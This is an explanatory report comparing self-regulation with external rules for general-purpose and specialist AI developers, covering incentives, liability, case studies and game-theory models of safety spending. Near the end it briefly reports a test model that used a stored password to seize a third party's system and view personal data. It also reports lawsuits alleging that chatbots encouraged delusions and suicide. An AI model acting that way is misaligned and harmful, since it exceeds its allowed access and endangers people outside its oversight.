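# When AI developers regulate themselves and when external rules are needed

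## What do self-regulation and general-purpose AI mean?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can limit the harm their products do by following safety rules they set for themselves, which is called self-regulation, or by obeying rules that a legislature, regulator or court imposes. How well each approach works depends partly on what the company sells.

DeepHealth sells software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software marks suspected abnormalities in four categories, including lung nodules and air around the lung. Because it does little else, the company can predict most of the ways it might cause harm, such as missing a nodule or marking one where there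 is none.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT, a chatbot that a customer can ask about an X-ray, then a rental contract, then a chemical reaction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask it about health each week, and health is only one subject. OpenAI cannot list in advance everything people will do with ChatGPT, and bad answers will hurt some people who have never used it.

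### General-purpose developers and specialists

A general-purpose AI developer builds a model that can be used for many tasks. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. The model is the underlying program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A specialist developer, such as DeepHealth, builds an AI tool for one field or task.

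The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. It defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. An inspector can check an X-ray tool against its intended purpose, but can learn much less from doing this for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

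Whether a company develops general-purpose AI depends on the range of tasks its models can do, and the company's technical vocabulary is a poor guide to that. DeepHealth says its software is built on a "foundation model", a term more often used for general-purpose models. But DeepHealth trained that model on chest X-rays, and it can't be used for unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract.

### The supply chain

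A specialist can build its tool from scratch or adapt a general-purpose model. If it adapts one, it pays the general-purpose developer for access and fits the model to its own field. It may train the model further on its own data, write standing instructions for it, connect it to company records or block certain kinds of answer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, call the two parties the generalist and the domain specialist. They point out that several companies in turn contribute to the technology before it reaches consumers.

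*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of rival travel agencies whose customer chatbots all run on the same model. A traveller asks about cancellation terms, and the chatbot gives legal advice it is not qualified to give. Either the model's developer or the agency could have made this less likely. In Tsoy's account, the developer first decides how much safety work to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then decides how much safety work to add before competing for customers. An agency benefits from the developer's safety work and its own, but not from that of its rivals.

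The example also shows that a specialized tool can keep the broad abilities of the model it is built on, since the agency's booking assistant will also discuss contract law.

EU law gives the companies in this chain separate duties. Developers of general-purpose AI must give information and documentation to the companies that build on their models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The law firm CMS adds in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only in some cases.

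Some companies both develop models and build products on them. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps. In July, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) described experts' views of the benefits and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools that run on their own models. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a product on its own model is a "downstream provider", just as an outside customer would be.

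In such a case it helps to ask which role the company has in a given product. OpenAI has to consider every use of GPT at once, but when it sells a health product it can concentrate on one field, and it reports working with more than 260 physicians over two years. It still doesn't go as far as DeepHealth, because it describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the United States, a maker's statement of what its software is for largely determines whether the software counts as a medical device. That boundary is still changing, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

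### From a company's own policy to law

The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defines self-regulation as companies designing and enforcing the rules that apply to them. Most writers use the term for groups of companies. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, covers only firms that agree with one another to follow a set of rules. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on law and economics, accepts that a single firm's internal standards are literally self-regulation, but notes that lawyers normally mean a collective constraint. The wider sense, which includes single firms, is more useful for AI because developers have made many of their safety promises in policies that each wrote alone.

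Between a private policy and a statute lie several intermediate forms.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | The company, or an auditor of its choice | Nobody under the policy itself; customers, staff and investors can leave |
| Collective code | Several companies together, often through an association | Usually each company for itself | Nobody formally; other members can apply pressure |
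| Collective code with audits and sanctions | Several companies together | An industry body or outside auditor | The industry body, for example by fines, publicity or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, under an agency that can approve, change or overrule its rules | The industry body, with the agency watching it | The industry body, and the agency above it |
| Law | A legislature, agency or court | An agency, or a court when someone sues | An agency or court |

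A company's own policy is the easiest form of self-regulation to weaken, because the company can rewrite it. But *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI even where no AI statute applies. A developer that advertises a safeguard it does not have is therefore taking a legal risk.

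Under a collective code alone, companies accept the same rules but may still judge their own compliance. When audits and sanctions are added, someone else judges it. According to the OECD, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory programme in the US advertising industry, recommends changes to advertisements and can refer advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the FTC. The programme relies on the FTC for prosecution because it has no power to prosecute anyone itself.

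In supervised self-regulation, government is permanently involved. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for US stockbroking firms, inspects the firms and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves those rules and can change them. At the far end of the range is external regulation, such as medical-device law, and DeepHealth had no say in whether that law applied to its software.

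Real schemes do not always fit one row of the table. In 2010 the US telecoms regulator proposed a rule on unexpectedly large phone bills. It then put the rule on hold in favour of a revised code from the wireless industry's association, but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply. On paper this was a collective code, but the companies that signed it knew the regulator might impose a rule instead.

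Ogus classifies such cases on two scales, one for independence from government and one for legal force. An arrangement can be high on one and low on the other, and its position can change. For example, the US toy industry's association developed a safety standard in 1976, and a federal agency later turned it into a mandatory rule.

Another common classification comes from Bartle and Vass. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019) uses it for a British government review. The five types range from "tacit" schemes, in which public authorities have little explicit role, to "co-operative" ones, in which regulator and industry operate a statutory scheme together. Because the classification measures only the state's role, a private code with strict outside audits and a private code with none could both count as tacit. This makes it a crude way to judge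 AI companies' promises.

Voluntary testing by government is a different arrangement. In June 2026 a White House executive order set up a framework under which developers may give federal agencies access to frontier models shortly before release. BBB National Programs argued that such review does not replace accountability, which usually also needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organisation runs self-regulatory programmes and so has an interest in recommending them, but its distinction between review and accountability is sound, because officials may learn a great deal from examining a model and still have no rule to hold its developer to.

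### Externality, free-riding and commitment

According to Ogus, companies' own standards need no legal backing when suppliers compete, buyers have adequate information about what they are buying, and there are no externalities.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a fraudster pays for a chatbot and uses it to write convincing emails, the people who lose their savings had no part in the sale. A safety investment is money, time or speed that a developer gives up to make harm less likely. Such an investment could have protected the victims, but the paying customer may not value it at all.

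Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising the same restraint. If four developers delay their models for extra tests, and legislators conclude that no law is needed, a fifth developer that skipped the tests also avoids the law and gets to market first. The OECD counts free-riding among the persistent problems of self-regulation, because firms outside a scheme avoid the expense of complying with it but may still benefit considerably if it keeps formal regulation away.

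A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes someone for breaking a promise they would later be tempted to break. A developer would have one if it deposited $100 million with a trustee and lost the money if it released a model before completing its safety tests. The promise to test becomes much harder to keep when a rival is about to launch. The law can impose the penalty instead of a trustee. Laufer and colleagues describe a safety floor, a minimum level of safety required by a rule, as a commitment device when it binds both the general-purpose developer and the specialist, because neither can then leave all the safety work to the other.

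### Emergence, compliance and effect

People who say that self-regulation "works" may mean that companies have set up a scheme and joined it, that members follow its rules, or that the rules reduce harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The OECD reports that British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the following year found that they did not fully comply with them. Other schemes fail earlier, when companies decide whether to join. McEntaggart and colleagues cite codes on marketing food to children, where participation was too low for the scheme to reach its goals whatever other incentives it offered. The standards that food and alcohol companies write for their own marketing also tend to be weak, they found, so a company can comply fully and change very little.

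Most companies in an industry can sign a code that reduces harm only slightly. Suppose that ten companies each cause a tenth of an industry's harm. Six of them sign a code, three of the six follow it, and following it cuts a company's harm by a fifth. Total harm then falls by 6 percent. A weaker rule that cut each company's harm by 8 percent would do more good if all ten followed it. McEntaggart and colleagues note that lower standards may attract more participants, and that small improvements by many companies can be worth more than large ones by a few.

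If one company accounts for most of the danger, its refusal to join a self-regulation scheme may matter more than the participation of nine others. The OECD also holds that high coverage and compliance become more critical as the potential harm to consumers becomes more serious.

The effect of self-regulation is the hardest of the three to establish. Careful companies may be the first to join a code, in which case its members would have fewer accidents than outsiders even if the code changed nothing. Studies do not often rule this out. The OECD drew on 23 case studies, most of which lacked independent evaluation, and left out areas where self-regulation had been ineffective. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and found only one study with an experimental design. Many of the others relied on firms' accounts of their own motives.

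## Why do general-purpose and specialised developers have different safety incentives?

A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure if it saves the company more than it costs. Suppose a round of testing costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. If the company would bear half of that harm through lost sales, fines or damages, the testing saves it $2.5 million and is worth buying. If the company would bear only a tenth, the testing saves it $500,000, so it will skip the testing and leave other people to bear $4.5 million of expected harm.

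In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) trace a company's safety incentives to market forces, liability law and regulation. Like Ogus, they expect a well-functioning market with fully informed buyers to produce enough safety by itself. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded that AI companies have the same incentives as other companies, but weaker. They assumed that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, and said they did not find the assumption plausible.

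The argument is about AI companies in general, but it suggests that specialised developers have a stronger incentive to take care than general-purpose ones, because they are likely to bear a larger share of the harm they cause.

### Tracing harm and assigning liability

If DeepHealth's software fails to mark a lung nodule, the hospital still has the X-ray and the software's output, and a later scan may show that the nodule was there. A chatbot's part in an injury is harder to isolate, because the user has often also searched the web, talked to relatives and made other choices. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. He will have to persuade a court that the advice caused the delay, and the record of his conversations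 with ChatGPT should help.

Other harms come from many companies' products, each contributing a little. Askell and colleagues give the example of falling trust in online sources. A court could not easily hold any one company liable for that loss.

In the United States, the maker of a defective product can be liable for harm even if it took reasonable care, while the supplier of a service is usually liable only for carelessness. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it an open legal question whether AI systems are products or services. A car maker would find it much harder to argue that it sells a service.

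The uncertainty is greater for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes for days. Anthropic told investors that customers and users might bring claims over what rogue agents do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The company was also unsure how far its contracts would protect it, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* notes.

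### What buyers and testers can check

A hospital considering X-ray software can test it on old images with known diagnoses, and its radiologists can judge the results. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Askell and colleagues compare such users to people trying to evaluate aviation software. Buyers who can't see a risk won't pay more to avoid it, and if they wait for accidents to reveal it, they or others may get hurt first.

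However, both general-purpose and specialised developers sell to businesses and to the public. Banks and software firms that buy access to Claude can test it on their own work, and many developers of specialist health apps sell directly to patients.

Testing is also easier when the product has one intended purpose, as the X-ray tool does. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, note that people can call a hammer safe even though someone could kill with it, because that is not its purpose. The developer of a chatbot meant to discuss almost everything cannot so easily dismiss a harmful conversation as misuse, and has no natural point at which to stop testing.

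The same breadth means that restrictions can make a general-purpose model less useful. Google had human raters check the answers of LaMDA, an early chatbot, against a list of unsafe outputs that included misinformation and unjust treatment of disadvantaged groups. Kempt and colleagues object that a chatbot can pass such a list and still give unsuitable answers, and that a long enough list would make it bland or useless. If OpenAI blocks questions about toxic chemicals, it turns away chemistry students as well as people who want to poison someone. The maker of a booking assistant can block the same questions without making its product less useful.

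Sector law often determines whether a specialised developer can sell its product at all. DeepHealth would have had no product to sell in the US if it had failed to satisfy the FDA. OpenAI avoids that risk by not presenting ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool.

### One accident, and other people's crimes

A company with one product can lose its whole business in one accident. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, financial advisers and many others, so a scandal in one field might not hurt its sales in the others.

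The protection is incomplete. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. That gives every frontier developer a reason to fear accidents, but it also makes a company's fate depend less on its own care, because a careless developer's accident also harms careful rivals.

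A company also cannot lose more than it owns. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Those sums far exceed the cost of an ordinary lawsuit, but Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss it could not pay.

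The biggest difference between the two kinds of developer is the risk of misuse. A criminal can do very little with software that marks lung nodules. By contrast, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its most capable models could provide "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are "incomplete", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Most victims of such an attack would not be Anthropic's customers, so they could not respond by cancelling a purchase.

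Victims of crimes committed with a chatbot's help could sue its developer, but developers have a strong defence. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to throw out the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If courts generally accept that argument, developers will rarely have to pay for the harm such crimes cause.

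### How size can favour general-purpose developers

Much of the cost of safety is fixed. A test for dangerous behaviour costs about the same to design whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. A $50 million programme that protects 500 million users costs 10 cents per user. A specialised developer with 50,000 users would have to spend $1,000 per user on the same programme, although it would seldom need one so broad.

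A large developer also has more money to lose. If an accident causes $100 million of harm, a start-up with $5 million in the bank will fail, its owners will lose $5 million, and the victims will go without the remaining $95 million. A company with Anthropic's reserves can pay in full, so it has reason to spend up to the full value of the harm it expects to prevent. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and small specialists are much more likely to be judgment-proof than frontier developers.

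Some of what a large developer does for safety also protects its own property. Almazora reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against model theft. Those defences made it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous system, but they also protected Anthropic's most valuable asset. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much the company would give up for safety measures that benefit only outsiders.

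Anthropic stresses safety to attract business customers, according to Ortutay, so it would have more to lose from a scandal than a company that had never raised the subject. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. This permits its directors to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much.

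A small specialist that builds on someone else's model can also blame the model when something goes wrong, and the model's developer can blame the way the specialist adapted it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless car makers are specialised developers with unusually strong safety incentives. Their cars can kill people in public, cameras record what the cars do, and California requires permits to run them.

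On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging.

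Cruise disputed that. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the whole video to officials, but connection problems had interfered with playback and the employees had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

By then Cruise had halted its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably not the only cause.

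Losing its permits and regulators' trust damaged Cruise far more than the official penalties did. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors and $112,500 to California's utilities commission.

A company that can lose everything in one accident has strong reasons both to prevent accidents and to play down any that happen. The federal penalties were for incomplete or false reports about the crash. A threat to close a business therefore works better when regulators can find out what happened without relying on the company.

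Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has so far avoided Cruise's fate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. A general-purpose developer would struggle to produce an equivalent figure, because nobody has agreed on how to measure chatbot use or what counts as a harmful incident.

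On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways despite the company's good average safety record, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

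California restricted one dangerous use before anyone was injured and left the rest of the business running. It could do this because it already had a permit system and because "driving on freeways" is easy to define and forbid. These facts support the simple claim about specialists, but they result as much from road law as from specialisation. Cruise and Waymo also had rich parent companies, so their cases provide little evidence of how a specialist behaves when it is short of cash.

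### Mental health

In 2017 the psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot, a chatbot that offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression. People with clinical training wrote its replies in advance, so it could not improvise dangerous advice. That year Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile published a trial of 70 young adults, some of whom used Woebot for two weeks while the rest received an electronic book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell significantly more in the Woebot group. The trial was small and short, and Darcy ran the company, but few consumer chatbots had any such evidence.

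Woebot Health withdrew the app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the company did so mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. The company also wanted to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but Darcy said the FDA had not worked out how to regulate them. This is the founder's own account, and competition from free chatbots that could talk about anything may also have contributed.

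Meanwhile, people took the same problems to those chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people a week, close to the number who ever used Woebot.

Some of them, or their families, have sued. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers a suit by a Canadian mother whose daughter died. Courts have not yet tested these claims.

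Litigation seems to have affected OpenAI's behaviour. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them in September. It may already have been working on them, but the timing suggests that a lawsuit can at least make a developer act sooner.

Sector law gave Woebot a strong incentive to prove its product safe, and the company responded by leaving the market. Whether that made patients safer depends on where they went. Those who turned to a human therapist may have gained, but others who switched to a general chatbot replaced a scripted tool with one that can say almost anything. If a rule covers only products that companies describe as medical, only those companies have to comply, and a general-purpose developer can serve the same people by describing its product differently.

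### Legal research

Lawyers seem like ideal customers for a careful specialised developer because they can judge legal arguments and check citations, and they suffer if a citation is false. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big legal publishers, sold AI research tools as a solution to that problem. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database of real legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

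*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the tools with about 200 legal questions. Answers counted as hallucinations if they misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, as did one of Thomson Reuters's tools. Another Thomson Reuters tool, in its Westlaw service, hallucinated on 33 percent. GPT-4, a general model with no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent.

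The specialist products were better on that measure, but not by as much as their advertising implied. The order was less clear for completely accurate answers. LexisNexis's tool answered 65 percent of the questions completely accurately, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4 and 42 percent for Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters' other tool hallucinated less partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions.

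Expert buyers had not forced the publishers to do better, probably because no lawyer could work out a tool's error rate from a few searches. Measuring it took a research team, which checked answers to hundreds of questions by hand. Thomson Reuters at first refused the team access to the Westlaw tool. Court fines also put no direct pressure on the publishers, because judges fine the lawyer who files a false citation, not the company whose software produced it.

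Newer tests show a smaller gap. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison using 200 questions on US law. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT all scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, against 69 percent for a group of lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools, but they were better at citing proper authority. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters had a product in the comparison, and a company that expects a poor result has good reason not to take part.

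Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which 127 law students did legal tasks with a specialist tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster and often improved their work. Work done with o1-preview also contained more hallucinations, while work done with the specialist tool contained about as many as work done without AI. The specialist tool retrieved information from a legal database, so the experiment supports the value of building for one field.

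All these products are old as of December 2026, and the exact percentages will have changed. The tests still show that a specialist's data and design can give it an advantage even if its incentives are not especially strong, and that better general models can erode that advantage.

### Lawsuits and the share prospectus

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, especially to parents. They cite conversations in which the product encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

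Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want courts to make it change how ChatGPT works and pay penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections, and that it would work with the states on industry-wide policies.

Private plaintiffs add to the pressure. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and other lawyers filed four suits on the same day as the eight states, adding to a dozen earlier ones. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of the earlier cases are now together in a California court proceeding.

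A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by making its product match its promises, but it can also promise less, which is cheaper. Other claims concern the product itself. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or to restrict the use of ChatGPT, particularly by minors. Iowa also has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, and some states want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.

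The states rely partly on whistleblowers' warnings and OpenAI's own admissions about agents that misbehaved. Such evidence helps a court, but using it may lead other developers to write less down. Cruise faced a similar temptation after its crash.

Anthropic's prospectus, written under a duty to investors, lists possible claims against the company for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer-protection law and failure to warn. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, on subjects including product safety.

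Anthropic has already incurred some costs. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. The settlement concerned copyright, not physical harm, but it shows that courts can impose large costs on a general-purpose developer when the victims are identifiable and the law is reasonably clear.

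The section on risks fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Ortutay compares this with 38 pages of risk disclosures to investors from SpaceX, a rival. The length is poor evidence of caution, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Chakravorti (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

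That complaint is right about a limit of investor disclosure. Anthropic only has to describe harm to the public when the harm might reduce the value of its shares. The company also warns investors that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing might hurt its competitive position, so shareholders are told that they could lose money from too much safety work as well as too little.

Some of the harm in the filing involved no customers. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, a mistake left four models connected to the internet, and they reached real systems. Almazora describes one case in which an early version of a model used a stored password to take control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Customers could not have punished the company by choosing a rival's product, because the model was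 still in testing.

### Where specialists have weak incentives

Even an AI system with a narrow purpose can mainly harm people who did not buy it. Courts in the United States use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial. This software has an expert buyer and a testable purpose. Yet Askell and colleagues point out that if it is biased, the harm falls mainly on defendants, who did not choose it and cannot switch to a competitor. The buyer may not notice the bias, because a defendant wrongly kept in jail has no chance to prove the prediction false.

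Facial recognition raises the same problem on a larger scale. A police force may be satisfied with a system that works well, but a more accurate system can make it easier to track political opponents or suppress protest. When it is used this way, a system that does its intended task better also does more harm to people other than the buyer.

Microsoft, which sold facial recognition technology, called in 2018 for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing its risks. Askell and colleagues explain this call by noting that even a company that would prefer to prevent misuse may find that safeguards cost more than they return if it cannot be held liable and no regulation prevents the misuse.

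## Who pays for safety when one company builds a model and others adapt it?

A travel agency that builds its chatbot on another company's model can pay for safety work itself or leave it to the model's developer. How the two companies divide this work affects how safe the chatbot is, what the work costs and who pays for it.

Economists study such choices with games, simplified situations in which each company wants only profit and can foresee how the others will respond. Tsoy's game has one general-purpose developer and several competing firms, while Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse one developer and one specialist. The two papers' conclusions differ on whether a weak safety rule can make products less safe. Neither paper uses data from real companies, so their numbers illustrate how incentives work rather than estimate actual spending.

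### Ten travel agencies and one developer

Suppose there are ten rival travel agencies in Tsoy's example. The developer first chooses how much safety training to give the model (n), then bargains with each agency over its access fee (t). Each agency adds its own safety training (k) and then decides how much to sell (q).

Safety training uses examples that teach the model, for instance, not to give unqualified legal advice. Both n and k count such examples, and n = 1 stands for a model with no extra training. The game has these other main quantities:

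| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of agencies | 10 |
| ρ | Transferability: how well the developer's general examples work for an agency's task | 0.5 |
| λ_p and λ | Cost of one example to the developer and to an agency | 1 each |
| φ | Developer's bargaining power: the share of an agency's gain from the model that the developer obtains through the fee | 0.5 |
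| γ | Similarity of the agencies' services, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |

The developer's n examples help an agency as much as n^ρ of its own. When ρ is 0.5, n^ρ is the square root of n, so 25 examples from the developer help an agency only as much as 5 of its own. But the developer's examples help all ten agencies at once.

A finished chatbot's safety is the sum of the two contributions, k + n^ρ. Accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to the cost of each sale, through fines or a damaged reputation. Here b is the avoidable accident cost with no extra training, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. In the main version of the game, only the agencies bear these costs.

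An agency adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. That point is its target, k_m:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A measures how much profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises. The target therefore rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of training. The agency supplies whatever part of the target the developer's work hasn't covered, so k = k_m − n^ρ, and adds nothing if the developer has already passed the target.

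### Why competing agencies spend more than suits the industry

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. With ten agencies and γ at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that for every $6 an agency gains by cutting its costs, the other nine lose $4.50 in total. The industry gains only $1.50, but the agency bases its decision on the full $6, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If β is 1, its target is twice as high as the industry's ideal.

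This is overspending judged by the companies' profits alone. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which adds customers' benefit from their purchases to those profits. With ten agencies, the agencies' targets exceed that level too once γ is above about 0.42. But market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to customers. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the ideal amount of safety work can rise because preventing accidents becomes more valuable, or fall because safer agencies sell more and every sale carries some risk that training cannot remove.

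More competition does not always increase safety, either. As the number of agencies grows, each sells less and has less to gain from reducing the cost of accidents. If γ stays at 0.5 and β at 1, going from two agencies to ten cuts each agency's target by a third. The developer's incentive grows, however, because the same training now serves more customers.

### Why the developer may spend too little

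Suppose the developer charges each agency a flat subscription and has trained the model up to level 6.25. One more example would cost the developer 1 and save each agency about 0.2, or about 2 for all ten. The developer would get half of that saving through higher fees, which only just covers the cost, so it stops training at that level.

The industry would do better if the developer continued to level 25, where one more example costs 1 and saves the ten agencies 1 in total. The general formula for the developer's choice, while the agencies are still adding their own examples, is:

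n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

With the example's values, this is (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or 6.25. A developer that captured the whole benefit (φ = 1) would invest 25. Halving the developer's bargaining power therefore cuts its investment by three quarters in this example.

By the time the developer negotiates with the agencies, it has already paid for training and cannot get the money back. An agency can therefore claim half the benefit without having paid half the cost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

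The agencies could pay the developer to do more on safety. Raising safety from 6.25 to 25 would cost the developer 18.75 and bring in 12.5 in extra fees, leaving it 6.25 worse off. Each of the ten agencies would gain 1.25 after paying its higher fee, for a total of 12.5. Together they could cover the developer's loss and still be 6.25 better off. But no agency would do this alone, since it would spend 6.25 to gain 1.25, and each would prefer to let the other nine pay.

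Charging by use makes the shortfall worse. Developers often charge for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A higher charge per token raises an agency's cost on every sale, which weakens it against its rivals. In the example, each dollar the developer collected this way would cost the agency about $1.23 in profit, so the agency would agree to pay less, and the developer would stop at about 4.1 instead of 6.25.

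### When the shortfall makes the chatbot less safe

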